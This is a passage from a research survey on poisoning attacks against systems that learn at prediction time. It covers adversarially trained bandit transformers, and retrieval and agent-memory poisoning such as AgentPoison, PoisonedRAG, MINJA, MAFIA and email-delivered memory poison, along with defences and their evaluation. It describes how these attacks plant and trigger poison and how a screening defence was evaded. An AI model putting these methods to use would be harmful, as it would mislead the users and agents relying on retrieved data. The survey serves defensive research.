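For comparison, the study includes two bandit algorithms designed for false rewards. Robust Thompson sampling, from Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, adds a bonus to each option's estimated average so that an attacker can't make a good option look hopeless:

bonus = C / (number of times chosen + 1)

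C should be at least the total change the attacker makes to the rewards. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) introduces the other algorithm, crUCB. crUCB builds on UCB, a standard algorithm that favours options with high or uncertain average rewards, and discards a share of each option's highest and lowest rewards before averaging.

The table shows regret over 500 rounds when ε is 0.4 and the budget is 3. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

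| Algorithm | No attack | Random shifts | Attackers trained against this algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| crUCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

AT-DPT had by far the lowest regret against trained attackers, including attackers trained against the other algorithms, where its regret never exceeded 30. Without an attack, its regret was slightly higher than DPT's and about 1.5 times that of Thompson sampling.

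The robust algorithms did badly partly because the attack changes the rewards so much. In this setting the total change is about 120. With C at that value, the bonus stays above 1 until an option has been chosen 119 times, so choosing five options that often would use up the whole run. Sasnauskas and colleagues found that the recommended settings did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling, and lowered C to 0.5. That improved the results, but the algorithm's guarantee no longer applies.

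Trimming has a different problem because it can also remove honest rewards. If the attacker pushes 40% of an option's rewards far down, crUCB discards them as the lowest 40%, but it also discards the highest 40%, which are honest. Only the lowest third of the honest rewards remain, and with this noise their average is about 0.33 too low. If the attacker falsifies 10% of the rewards and crUCB trims 10% from each end, the error is only about 0.06. This fits the measured results at 10% false rewards, where crUCB's regret was 18.9 under attackers trained against AT-DPT, not far above AT-DPT's 14.1.

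Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that AT-DPT does something like Thompson sampling with a corrected account of where rewards come from:

p(reward | option) = (1 − ε) · p(reward | honest) + ε · p(reward | falsified)

If an option's average reward is 0.7, an honest reward of −0.8 would be five standard deviations below it, so under this formula a reward of −0.8 is almost certainly false and carries little information about the option's value. Ordinary Thompson sampling would average it in. This is a plausible reading of the results, but nobody has tested it on AT-DPT. Chen and colleagues found that even unattacked DPT is not an exact Thompson sampler, which is a reason for caution.

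### Attacks unlike those in training

AT-DPT did slightly worse than every other algorithm against random shifts, and these shifts hurt it more than the trained attacks did. This suggests that it learned its attackers' patterns as well as a general caution about rewards. A trained attacker tends to treat the best option differently from the rest, so its shifts can reveal which option is best.

Results from linear bandits, where the options share a common structure, support the same conclusion. AT-DPT's regret was 1.4 when 20% of rewards were falsified by attackers trained against it, compared with 3.9 when none were. False rewards should not make the problem easier unless the agent can learn something from the attack's pattern, which a real attacker could change.

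AT-DPT had the same weakness in the budget tests. After training against attackers with a budget of 1, it had a regret of 34.9 against trained attackers with a budget of 5, well below that of the other algorithms. But under random shifts with a budget of 5, its regret rose to 69.8, the highest of all, while crUCB's was 41.9. AT-DPT also did worse against attackers trained on DPT when it had been trained on random shifts instead of strong attackers, with a regret of about 40, compared with 24 for the usual version.

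Sasnauskas and colleagues also built adaptive attackers, transformers that read the agent's past choices and true rewards before picking each false reward. The table shows regret under attackers trained against AT-DPT, again with ε = 0.4.

| Algorithm | Adaptive attackers | Fixed-shift attackers | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT trained on fixed shifts | 88.1 | 22.8 | 13.8 |
| AT-DPT trained on adaptive attackers | 37.1 | 38.0 | 21.3 |
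| DPT | 97.9 | 61.6 | 12.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 90.2 | 106.3 | 9.1 |
| crUCB | 85.1 | 88.4 | 15.8 |

AT-DPT trained only on fixed shifts did no better than crUCB against adaptive attackers, though most of the figures for those attackers have a margin of about 20 either way. Training on adaptive attackers restored much of the protection, but it raised regret against fixed shifts by two thirds, a difference the paper calls "quite small". It also raised regret without an attack, though that figure varied a lot between runs. A developer therefore has to guess which kind of attack to expect. The study leaves training on a mixture of attacks to future work.

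These tests may still understate the danger. The attackers were not the strongest possible, since those trained against AT-DPT did more harm to Thompson sampling than those trained against Thompson sampling itself. AT-DPT's attackers also learned alongside an agent that was still changing. Someone with a copy of the finished model could train new attackers against it, but the study does not report doing this.

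### Beyond bandits

In many tasks, an action also changes the situation the agent faces next. In one such test, the agent moves around a grid of 25 cells with two hidden goals, one worth 1 point per step and the other worth 2. The attacker can change an observed reward by one point. In one training run, the attacker raised the reward at the better goal from 2 to 3, a value the agent had never seen, and the agent moved to a cell with a lower reward and stayed there. After another round of training, the agent ignored the change.

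The table gives the average true reward per episode when 40% of rewards are exposed to the attack. Natural policy gradient (NPG), a conventional method, was first trained on each task for 100 episodes.

| Algorithm | No attack | Attackers trained against AT-DPT | Attackers trained against DPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 267.4 | 242.2 | 267.5 |
| DPT | 306.8 | 216.1 | 143.5 |
| NPG | 241.7 | 237.2 | 243.7 |

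The protection lowers reward more here, by about 13% compared with DPT when there is no attack. Against attackers trained to target AT-DPT, its lead over NPG was within the margin of error, although it needed far less practice.

In Miniworld, the agent sees a 3D room through 25-by-25-pixel images and must find the right one of four coloured boxes. AT-DPT earned 104.8 points per episode against attackers trained to target it, while DPT earned 81.2 against the same attackers. Without an attack, the two scored about the same.

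All these tasks are small, and the bandit model has only four layers. Adversarial training of that model took about 0.4 hours per run, after 3.4 hours of pretraining. A bigger obstacle than computation is that the method needs the correct action for each training example, which is easy to supply in a simulated bandit but often impossible elsewhere. When the researchers replaced 30% of the correct actions with the second-best option, AT-DPT's regret in the bandits rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without an attack.

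### Language models that learn from feedback

*Reward Is Enough* (2025) notes that most work on in-context reinforcement learning uses small models trained from scratch for games or robotics. But ordinary language models can also learn from rewards in their prompts. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories and told them only whether each answer was right. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. When the researchers reversed all the rewards, the models they tested hardly improved. Reversing 10% of the rewards did little harm to a version of the method that builds each prompt from a random selection of past answers.

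This tolerance may not extend to a deliberate attack. Suppose a system keeps only the answers marked correct, and 10% of the marks are reversed at random. If the model's accuracy is 6.2%, about 63% of the answers the system keeps would be wrong, but they would be scattered over many categories, much like random labels. An attacker who approved only one kind of wrong answer would give the model a consistent pattern to copy. Monea and colleagues did not test such an attack.

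In programming, the feedback often comes from test cases. *COBALT* (2026) reports that even recent language models change their code to satisfy incorrect test results. Training on altered feedback reduced this behaviour, but a considerable amount remained. This weakness would matter more in an agent that saves such feedback in its memory and reuses it in later tasks.

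## Poisoned retrieval stores and agent memory

An agent that saves its past tasks soon has more records than fit in its context, so it must choose which ones to read again. A chatbot that answers from a company's documents has the same problem. Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An encoder, usually a small language model, turns each stored text into a vector. The encoder also turns each query into a vector, and a retriever puts the stored texts with the nearest vectors into the model's context.

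An attacker who plants a text in a retrieval store or an agent's memory succeeds only if the retriever fetches the text and the text then changes the model's answer.

### Getting the retriever to fetch the poison

Retrievers often measure nearness by cosine similarity:

similarity(query, text) = (query vector · text vector) / (length of query vector × length of text vector)

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but the ones in this invented example contain two. Each has length one, so the similarity is the dot product.

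| Record | Vector | Similarity to ordinary query (0.8, 0.6) | Similarity to triggered query (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Honest B | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| Honest C | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Poisoned | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.28 | 0.96 |

If the system fetches two records, the ordinary query retrieves A and B, and the poisoned record has no effect. A trigger that moves the query's vector to (−0.6, 0.8) retrieves the poisoned record and C. If the attacker added a second poisoned record close to the first, the triggered query would retrieve both poisoned records.

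Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, built an attack on this geometry. Each poisoned record is a demonstration that contains a trigger and a harmful action. In the backdoors that use fixed demonstrations, the poison is always in the prompt, but here the trigger also has to fetch it. The attacker therefore searches for trigger words that maximise

(average distance of triggered queries from clusters of ordinary ones) − λ · (average distance of triggered queries from their own centre)

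The first term moves triggered queries into an empty region of the vector space. The second keeps them close together, so that a few poisoned records can be retrieved for all of them. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The search also favours triggers that read naturally and make the harmful action likely. The attacker needs write access to the store, a copy of the encoder or a similar one, and some way to get the trigger into a user's query.

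Chen and colleagues tested three agents running on GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 models. The first made driving decisions using 23,000 past experiences, and the researchers planted 20 poisoned records (about 0.09% of the store) to make it stop suddenly. The second answered questions from 10,000 Wikipedia passages, with 4 poisoned records planted (about 0.04%). The third, EHRAgent, answered questions about health records using 700 past tasks, with 2 planted (about 0.3%), which exceeds the paper's stated rate of under 0.1%.

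On average, the retriever fetched only poisoned records in 81.2% of triggered tests, and the attack achieved its final effect in 62.6%. Accuracy on ordinary queries fell by 0.74%. The abstract gives an attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure rather than the 62.6% for the final effect.

Even 62.6% may be too high. Chen and colleagues also tried BadChain's triggers on the question-answering agent, including in one setting with Llama 3. In 1.2% of tests in that setting, the retriever fetched only poisoned records, and none of those tests produced the target action, yet the measured end-to-end success rate was 45.1%. This agent answered only 51.0% of questions correctly without any attack, so the end-to-end measure probably counts some ordinary errors as successful attacks.

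There is better evidence that the trigger works through retrieval. When Chen and colleagues dropped the first term from the search, retrieval success fell from 80.0% to 57.4% on the driving agent and from 65.5% to 25.5% on the question-answering agent. End-to-end success fell less, from 56.8% to 51.0% on the driving agent and from 58.6% to 42.0% on the question-answering agent.

### Getting the model to believe it

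An attacker who targets one question needs no trigger. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) targeted 100 questions and planted five texts for each in a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. In the main version of the attack, the attacker can't see the store, the retriever or the model. Each poisoned text consists of the question, which makes the text similar to the query, and a short passage that supports a false answer.

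The retriever fetched five texts per question. Zou and colleagues compared several kinds of poison with PaLM 2 as the answering model:

| Planted text | Share of fetched texts that were poisoned (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100 | 3 |
| Character string optimised to force the answer | 0 | 2 |
| False passage only | 48 | 69 |
| Question and false passage | 96 | 97 |

The first two rows show that an attack that succeeds at only one step achieves almost nothing. The third shows that getting a false passage retrieved can be easy, because a passage about the question's subject already resembles the question. On another dataset, the false passage alone succeeded every time.

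The five poisoned texts could fill all five retrieval slots, so the model usually saw only poisoned text. These results therefore don't show how it would weigh a false passage against true ones. Later papers, including *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *ToxicRAG* (2026), limit the attacker to one planted text per question. The 2025 paper reports that its attack still outperformed earlier ones.

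### Poisoning memory by asking questions

AgentPoison requires write access to the agent's memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that does not require this access. Any user can carry it out, because the agent saves each query along with its own reasoning in a memory that all users share.

An attacker might want questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks about A and adds a false explanation for why the agent should look under B. The agent follows the explanation and saves the result to memory. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the explanation. The agent keeps making the mistake because it now retrieves its earlier mistakes as demonstrations. Eventually it saves an ordinary-looking question together with the false reasoning, and it will retrieve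 this record when someone else asks about A.

On agents running GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attack queries produced a malicious record, and the agents mishandled 76.8% of later queries about the victim. But the agents' memories were small, starting with at most four records and gaining only 30 to 50 from other users. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of other users' queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of patient records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, though it stayed above 80% on two other tasks.

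*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises these settings as idealised. In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) retested MINJA on GPT-5.4-mini with 2,000 to 5,800 honest records already in memory, with and without a language model that screens incoming queries. They also designed a new attack, MAFIA, which places its records at selected points in memory and is designed to pass such a screen. The table gives attack success in per cent.

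| Task | MINJA, original test on GPT-4 | MINJA, large memory | MINJA, large memory and screen | MAFIA, large memory and screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 57.0 | 60.1 | 8.4 | 75.2 |
| Medication | 90.0 | 66.3 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| Online shopping | 77.4 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 56.7 |
| Data science | – | 29.6 | 14.8 | 63.0 |

The retest also gave the attacker more queries, 30 or 90 per victim instead of 15, so the first two columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, with a large memory, MINJA kept working on the medical tasks but mostly failed on the shopping tasks, and the screen stopped most of the attacks that still worked. MAFIA's results show that this protection depends on the attacker not planning for the screen. On one medication pair, MAFIA succeeded 57 to 83% of the time across four models. But it relies on the agent revealing some of its stored questions when asked, and it used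 300 queries to collect them.

### Poisoning memory through what the agent reads

An attacker may be able to poison an agent's memory without using the agent. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent false information by email and calendar invitation to assistants that save what they read. In one scenario, an email gives a new address for a colleague, and the assistant later sends the user's message there. Across five agents and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agents stored about 98% of the poison and acted on it about 60% of the time. Their memories covered only five simulated working days, so the poison competed with little other information.

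In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning over longer use. They added one malicious instruction to the result of a tool call, such as a document the agent had opened, then had the agent do a series of ordinary tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna with one of five memory systems. In the "optimised" runs, another model had revised the instruction for each memory system using feedback from practice runs. All figures are percentages.

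| Memory system | Runs that stored the poison | Later tasks that retrieved it | Tasks that acted on it, if retrieved | Runs affected at least once | Same, optimised poison | Runs affected after a long honest history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 45.7 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 24.7 | 30.1 | 12.9 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 16.7 | 50.5 | 0.0 |
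| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 14.5 | 39.8 | 21.8 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 38.7 | 66.7 | 45.2 |

The poison can fail at different points. Mem0 extracts facts before storing anything, which often removes the instruction. Graphiti stores nearly all the poison but returns short facts about how things are related, which may omit it. Without optimisation, agents that retrieve the poison act on it in at most a quarter of tasks. In Letta, optimisation helped mainly at this last step, raising the share from 24% to 64%.

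The runs in the final column began with about 50 honest conversations and mixed tasks from four domains. A run counts as affected if the attack worked at least once. Measured per task instead of per run, the highest rate was 5.3%.

When the agent acts on a poisoned record, it also saves a record of what it did, which adds more poison to its memory. Among A-MEM tasks where the agent retrieved poison, it retrieved these later copies, alone or with the original, in 40% of tasks with ordinary poison and 63% with optimised poison. Deleting the original record would leave the copies in place.

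Some agents load their memory automatically, so an attack on them doesn't depend on the poisoned entry being retrieved. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, compared OpenClaw, which reads its memory only when it decides to search it, with Hermes, which places its memory in the prompt at the start of every session. Both ran on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the poison in 34% of tests and later followed it in 17% of those cases, while Hermes stored it in 67% of tests and followed it in 65% of those cases. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack, then averaging across types, gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes also saves information more readily, so automatic loading explains only part of the gap.

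### Can attackers write to these stores?

In their position paper on the uses of data poisoning, He and colleagues object that most attack studies simply assume access to the data. Users usually collect their own demonstrations, which are few enough to check. Retrieval databases are often internal, and companies protect them with encryption and access controls. The strength of this objection depends on where the texts come from.

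An attacker can easily put text where a system that reads the public web might retrieve it, because anyone can publish a page. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. That estimate comes from research on copies of Wikipedia made for training, where an edit only has to survive until the next copy is made. A retrieval store that refreshes often would drop a reverted edit sooner.

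The objection is strongest for fixed demonstrations. A developer who copies a prompt template from a public collection could import poisoned examples, but research on attacks such as ICLAttack assumes that the attacker has access to the demonstrations and doesn't show how they would gain it. Checking the examples protects against wrong labels, but it works less well against ICLAttack, whose poisoned examples are correctly labelled.

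Access rules help less with records that many people write. Hospital staff have to be able to add to patients' files, and any of them could add something false. An inbox accepts text from strangers by design, so the attack by Torres and colleagues needs no stolen password.

For memory that stores past interactions, He and colleagues largely answer their own objection. They note that an attacker could plant records in agent memory through queries alone, and three of the paper's five authors also worked on MINJA. But MINJA depends on shared memory, so giving each user a separate memory would block it unless the attacker took over the victim's account. Separate memories would not stop poison that arrives in an email or a web page, because the victim's own agent saves it. *MemPoison* (2026) adds that many agents filter or rewrite information before storing it, a step that earlier attack studies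 left out. The results for Mem0 suggest that filtering or rewriting helps but is not enough.

Outside these benchmarks, Dash and colleagues cite what they call real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, and Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 Microsoft security report on the manipulation of AI memory for profit. Neither study describes the cases in detail or separates attacks on customers from demonstrations by security researchers, so these citations don't show how often such attacks succeed in practice.

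## What defences must cover when poison acts at prediction time

Most defences against data poisoning belong to the training stage. A developer audits the training set, searches the finished weights for a backdoor, or fine-tunes the model on clean data to overwrite one. These steps don't help when the model reads the poison in a prompt, a document store or a table as it answers. The weights are clean, so they contain nothing to find or repair, and a company that uses someone else's model may have no training set to audit. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues expect traditional defences to struggle with poisoned demonstrations for this reason.

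Poison is harder to defend against when an attacker can remove it soon after it takes effect. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) studies models that predict the label of one table row from labelled rows in their context, and distinguishes frozen contexts from live ones. An operator chooses a frozen context once and reuses it, so someone can check it in advance like a training set. A live context comes from a table that people are still editing, so a false row can affect the next prediction. If the attacker then deletes it, an investigator who opens the table a day later finds no poison and can't reproduce the prediction. Frequent retraining makes this problem more likely for an ordinary model, because it shortens the time between a false entry and its effect.

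### Filtering by unusual directions

A filter tries to remove poison before the model reads it. One method, spectral signatures, dates from 2018, when Tran, Li and Madry proposed it for backdoored training sets. The defender turns each example into a vector hᵢ, subtracts the average vector, and finds the direction v along which the examples vary most. Each example then gets a score:

scoreᵢ = | v · (hᵢ − average) |

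The filter removes the examples with the highest scores. If poisoned examples share a signal, that signal should shift them all in the same direction and create unusually large variation along it.

In a hypothetical case, eight clean examples lie at 0 along this direction and two poisoned ones at 10. The average is 2, so the clean examples score 2, the poisoned ones score 8, and the filter removes the poisoned ones. With eight poisoned examples and two clean ones, the average is 8, so the scores swap and the filter removes the clean ones.

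Very rare poison is also a problem. If a share p of the examples lies at distance D from the rest, it adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance, which is 16 in the first case. Four poisoned records among 10,000, as in one of the AgentPoison tests, would add only 0.04 at the same distance. The direction of greatest variation would then probably reflect an ordinary difference, such as topic.

Jhuma and Faisal applied such a filter to 50,285 tweets about a respiratory virus. Their prompts contained five tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral, and the intended classifier was Zephyr-7B, a small open model. They altered the wording of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tweets, encoded the tweets with a small sentence model and removed those with the highest scores. The filter flagged 874 tweets at every poison rate. They report that it detected 6.95% of the poison at the lowest rate and 1.74% at the highest,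 but these figures count every flagged tweet as poisoned.

Accuracy after filtering was 46.67% in all four cases, even when more than 98% of the poisoned tweets stayed in the pool. It therefore can't measure the benefit of removing poison. Seven correct answers out of 15 would give the same figure, so the labelled test set may have been tiny. The predictions also came from a placeholder function, not from Zephyr-7B.

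Even a well-tested version would work better on a large pool of examples than on a single prompt. In a prompt with five demonstrations, one always lies farthest from the average, and five are too few to tell whether that distance is suspicious. Paraphrasing, which weakened ICLPoison, avoids this problem because it changes every demonstration without having to identify the poisoned ones.

### Filters for retrieved texts

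Filters for retrieval systems have had far more testing, but much of it is unreliable. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences against retrieval poisoning in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026). At least eight used poisoned texts that shared a recognisable feature, which came from how the PoisonedRAG code assembles them. Five more used poisoned texts that were recognisable by their length or repetition. A filter can do well on such texts by picking up these features, without detecting the false claims.

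Kumar and Sahaym removed the recognisable feature from PoisonedRAG's texts and changed nothing else. The retriever still fetched 93% of them, but RAGuard, a filter that checks how probable a text is and how closely it matches the query, missed 76.3% of the poison, up from 19.1%. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which introduced RAGuard, had reported that the filter stayed highly effective when GPT-4 or human annotators reworded the poison, but those rewordings may have left the feature in place.

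A filter also needs a threshold above which it rejects a text. Kumar and Sahaym built a filter that caught all the poison in a medical collection. After they changed the form of the poisoned texts, the filter still scored a poisoned text as more suspicious than a clean one about 95% of the time, but it missed 98.6% of the poison because those texts' scores had fallen below the threshold. With a new threshold that rejected 5% of clean texts, it missed 32.1% of the poison. Twelve of the 21 evaluations report a detection rate without the share of clean texts the filter rejects at the same threshold.

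Defences can also cause errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with clean and poisoned texts, each with and without a defence. They found that existing defences prevented some attacks but also introduced answers containing the attacker's target. If a defence stopped 30 attacks and introduced 10 such answers, the attack success rate would reflect only the net reduction of 20.

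### Limiting the influence of each text

A defender who can't identify the poison can still limit how much any one text affects the answer. The defender splits the examples or retrieved texts into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and takes a vote among the answers.

Suppose five groups all give the same answer. An attacker who alters two examples can change at most two votes, so the original answer still wins by three to two. Altering three examples in different groups can reverse the result. Three altered examples in the same group change only one vote. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, state the general rule. A result withstands any k alterations if

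votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

Each alteration can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two votes. The guarantee holds whatever the altered examples contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to retrieved passages. Its method, RobustRAG, puts each of ten passages in its own group. It decides multiple-choice answers by a simple vote. Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so RobustRAG counts the keywords they share and has the model write a final answer from the frequent ones, without being given the passages again.

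The table shows results for Llama2-7B. The last column is the accuracy the method guarantees if an attacker controls one of the ten passages.

| Task | No defence, clean (%) | RobustRAG, clean (%) | RobustRAG, guaranteed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news, multiple choice | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| Recent news, short answers | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57 | 56 | 31 |

A guarantee of 34% means that the answers to 34% of the questions will stay correct whatever passage the attacker writes. The other answers might stay correct too, but the method can't prove it. When Xiang and colleagues planted one false passage for each news question, accuracy on short answers was 9% without the defence and 64% with it. Real attacks may therefore do much less damage than the worst case.

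The defence reduces quality more for long texts. In biography writing without an attack, the same version of RobustRAG lowered the quality score from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100. Responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long across the tests. The guarantee disappeared when the attacker controlled five of the ten passages. The tests used only 50 to 100 queries per dataset and left out questions that require combining facts from several passages, which isolated groups would probably handle badly.

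*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) loses less accuracy by using the vote only to choose documents. The model answers from each document separately, and a second model checks which answers contradict each other. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, favours higher-ranked documents in a tie, and writes the final answer from the full text of the documents it kept. The table shows scores for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, the lowest-ranked of which contained an instruction planted by the attacker.

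| Method | News questions, clean | News questions, attacked | Biographies, clean | Biographies, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 | 64 | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 70 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 76 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is weaker. If the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction checker is accurate enough, the probability of choosing only honest documents approaches 1 as the number of documents grows. With eight honest documents, the checker's rate of falsely reporting a contradiction between two honest answers must be below about 6%, and this limit tightens as documents are added. The checker that Shen and colleagues used is wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test of ordinary sentence pairs. That figure includes other kinds of mistake, but the condition is clearly demanding. In Kumar and Sahaym's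 tests, a contradiction check of this type rejected 42% of clean texts.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares whole subsets of the retrieved texts and picks one close to the majority in vector space. This requires more than half of the subsets to be free of poison. If two of ten texts are poisoned, 28 of the 45 pairs are clean, but if three are poisoned, only 21 are, which is fewer than half. When a fifth of the retrieved texts were poisoned, the method lowered attack success to 1% on MS MARCO, a set of search questions, with an accuracy of 71%.

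The PRA-RAG proof bounds how far poison can move the chosen vector, but this doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a text's meaning can change in an important way while its vector barely moves. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which changing one number in a document left its cosine similarity to the original above 0.999.

Voting protects a system only if the votes are based on different evidence. Mohanty and colleagues gave three models from different companies the same retrieved texts and compared their answers. When nearly all the texts were poisoned, the models' agreement score reached 0.96 while the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time. Using models from several companies is therefore not a substitute for splitting up the texts.

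The same voting rule could protect demonstrations, but each group would contain fewer examples from which to learn the task. There is still little work on guarantees for few-shot learning. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) provides guarantees for classifiers that compare an input with a few labelled examples. Its method discards extreme distances before averaging the rest. The paper names only one earlier method designed to certify few-shot classifiers.

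### Guarantees for training

Voting also works against poisoned training data, if the developer trains a separate model on each part of the dataset. Ghitu and Wicker extend this approach to generated text, where changing one token can affect all later ones. They distinguish a guarantee that the output won't change at all from a guarantee that it won't become a particular harmful output. The second is often more useful, since many changes of wording are harmless. Their method can certify an agent's tool calls when an attacker has altered up to 0.5% of the dataset, but running many models for every answer takes a lot of compute.

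The usual voting rule assumes that one altered example can completely control the model trained on it. For false labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation based on the models' internals.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead analyse the training of a single model. At each training step, they calculate a range for each weight that contains every value an attacker could cause. Suppose a batch has ten examples, the developer limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, and the attacker can replace one example. The attacker can then change the average gradient by at most 0.2, so with a step size of 0.1, the weight ends up within 0.02 of its clean value. The next step must allow for every weight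 in that range and for new poison, so the range tends to widen. After training, they bound the worst behaviour of any model whose weights lie within the final ranges.

A certificate of this kind offers no protection against a poisoned prompt. The attack doesn't change the weights, so each weight's range shrinks to a single value and the certificate holds even though the model gives the wrong answer. A system that learns both in training and from its context needs a separate guarantee for each.

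### Controlling the source

Alparslan argues that three familiar security requirements should extend to the context: access control, traceability and validation before each prediction.

Anyone who can write to the source of a live context can influence the model's predictions. Operators should grant write access only to people who need to record cases, and read-only access to everyone else. They should also restrict who can change the software that assembles the context, because whoever controls it decides which rows the model reads. The ways of assembling a context are becoming more varied. Some databases can run a tabular model directly on their own tables, and agents can gather a context in response to a plain-language request.

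Access control can't keep out everyone who might add something false, so the operator should also log the context for each prediction, where it came from and the state of the software that assembled it. The log keeps the evidence after an attacker deletes a row, and knowing that it exists may deter insiders. It only works if the attacker can't edit it. In agent memory, such a log could also show which records an agent wrote after reading a poisoned one, helping to find the later copies of poison that Yang and colleagues observed.

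The operator has to validate the data before every prediction, since they don't know which query an attacker will target. Monitoring the model's overall performance is not a substitute, because an attack can change one prediction and barely affect the rest. In Alparslan's experiments, poisoned rows in the context changed the chosen prediction but moved the average performance score on the other queries by at most 0.001. If an attacker adds exact copies of the query row with a false label, a simple search for duplicates is enough to find them, but it would miss a row that only resembles the query.

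The EU's AI Act requires measures against attacks on both the training data and the input data of high-risk systems. A context resembles input data because the model reads it at prediction time, and training data because the model draws examples from it. Alparslan leaves open how the law would classify it. NIST recommends access controls, data validation and proof of where data came from as defences against targeted poisoning.

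### Does knowing the mechanism help defenders?

Defenders can use an account of how an attack works to decide what to monitor or change. TIARA flattens attention because triggers concentrate it, and ICLShield chooses clean demonstrations according to a theory of competing tasks. But attackers can also learn what to avoid from a published detector.

Mohanty and colleagues tested their own defence, TriShieldRAG, against an attacker who had read its design. TriShieldRAG screens documents when they enter the store, re-ranks retrieved documents by trust, and uses agreement among three models to choose the answer. It cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%. The informed attacker changed only the documents' formatting, which got all 500 past the first screen, and the other two layers didn't make up for it. This attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% without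 any defence, and required no access to the retriever and no automated search.

The same thing happened repeatedly with image classifiers. Mohanty and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner defeated ten proposed detectors by designing attacks against each one. Later teams broke most of the nine defences accepted at one conference, and then 13 more. Sosnin and colleagues describe the result as an "arms race" in which even the latest defence offers no guarantees.

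Few defences against in-context poisoning have been tested against an attacker who adapts to them. The ICLShield paper reports no such test, and neither do Jhuma and Faisal. Kumar and Sahaym tested their filter this way, and 97.7% of the poisoned texts got through. Adversarial training includes an adapting attacker by design, but the bandit experiments showed that its protection can fail against a kind of attacker absent from training.

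How much a detector helps depends on how much evading it weakens the attack. PoisonedRAG's texts hardly needed the feature that made them detectable, whereas the backdoors that best evaded TIARA became weaker in the process. It is therefore useful to establish whether an attack really depends on the mechanism a detector checks, because if it does, evading the detector also weakens the attack. But the mechanism must also distinguish poison from clean data. A poisoned document must resemble the query to be retrieved, and so must the clean documents that answer it.

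Voting guarantees depend on how many texts the attacker's access lets them put into the context, not on secrecy or on recognising the poison. If planted texts fill every retrieval slot, as PoisonedRAG's could, every group that votes contains poison. A guarantee that covers one corrupted passage in ten is therefore not enough for a store that lets one account add any number of documents.
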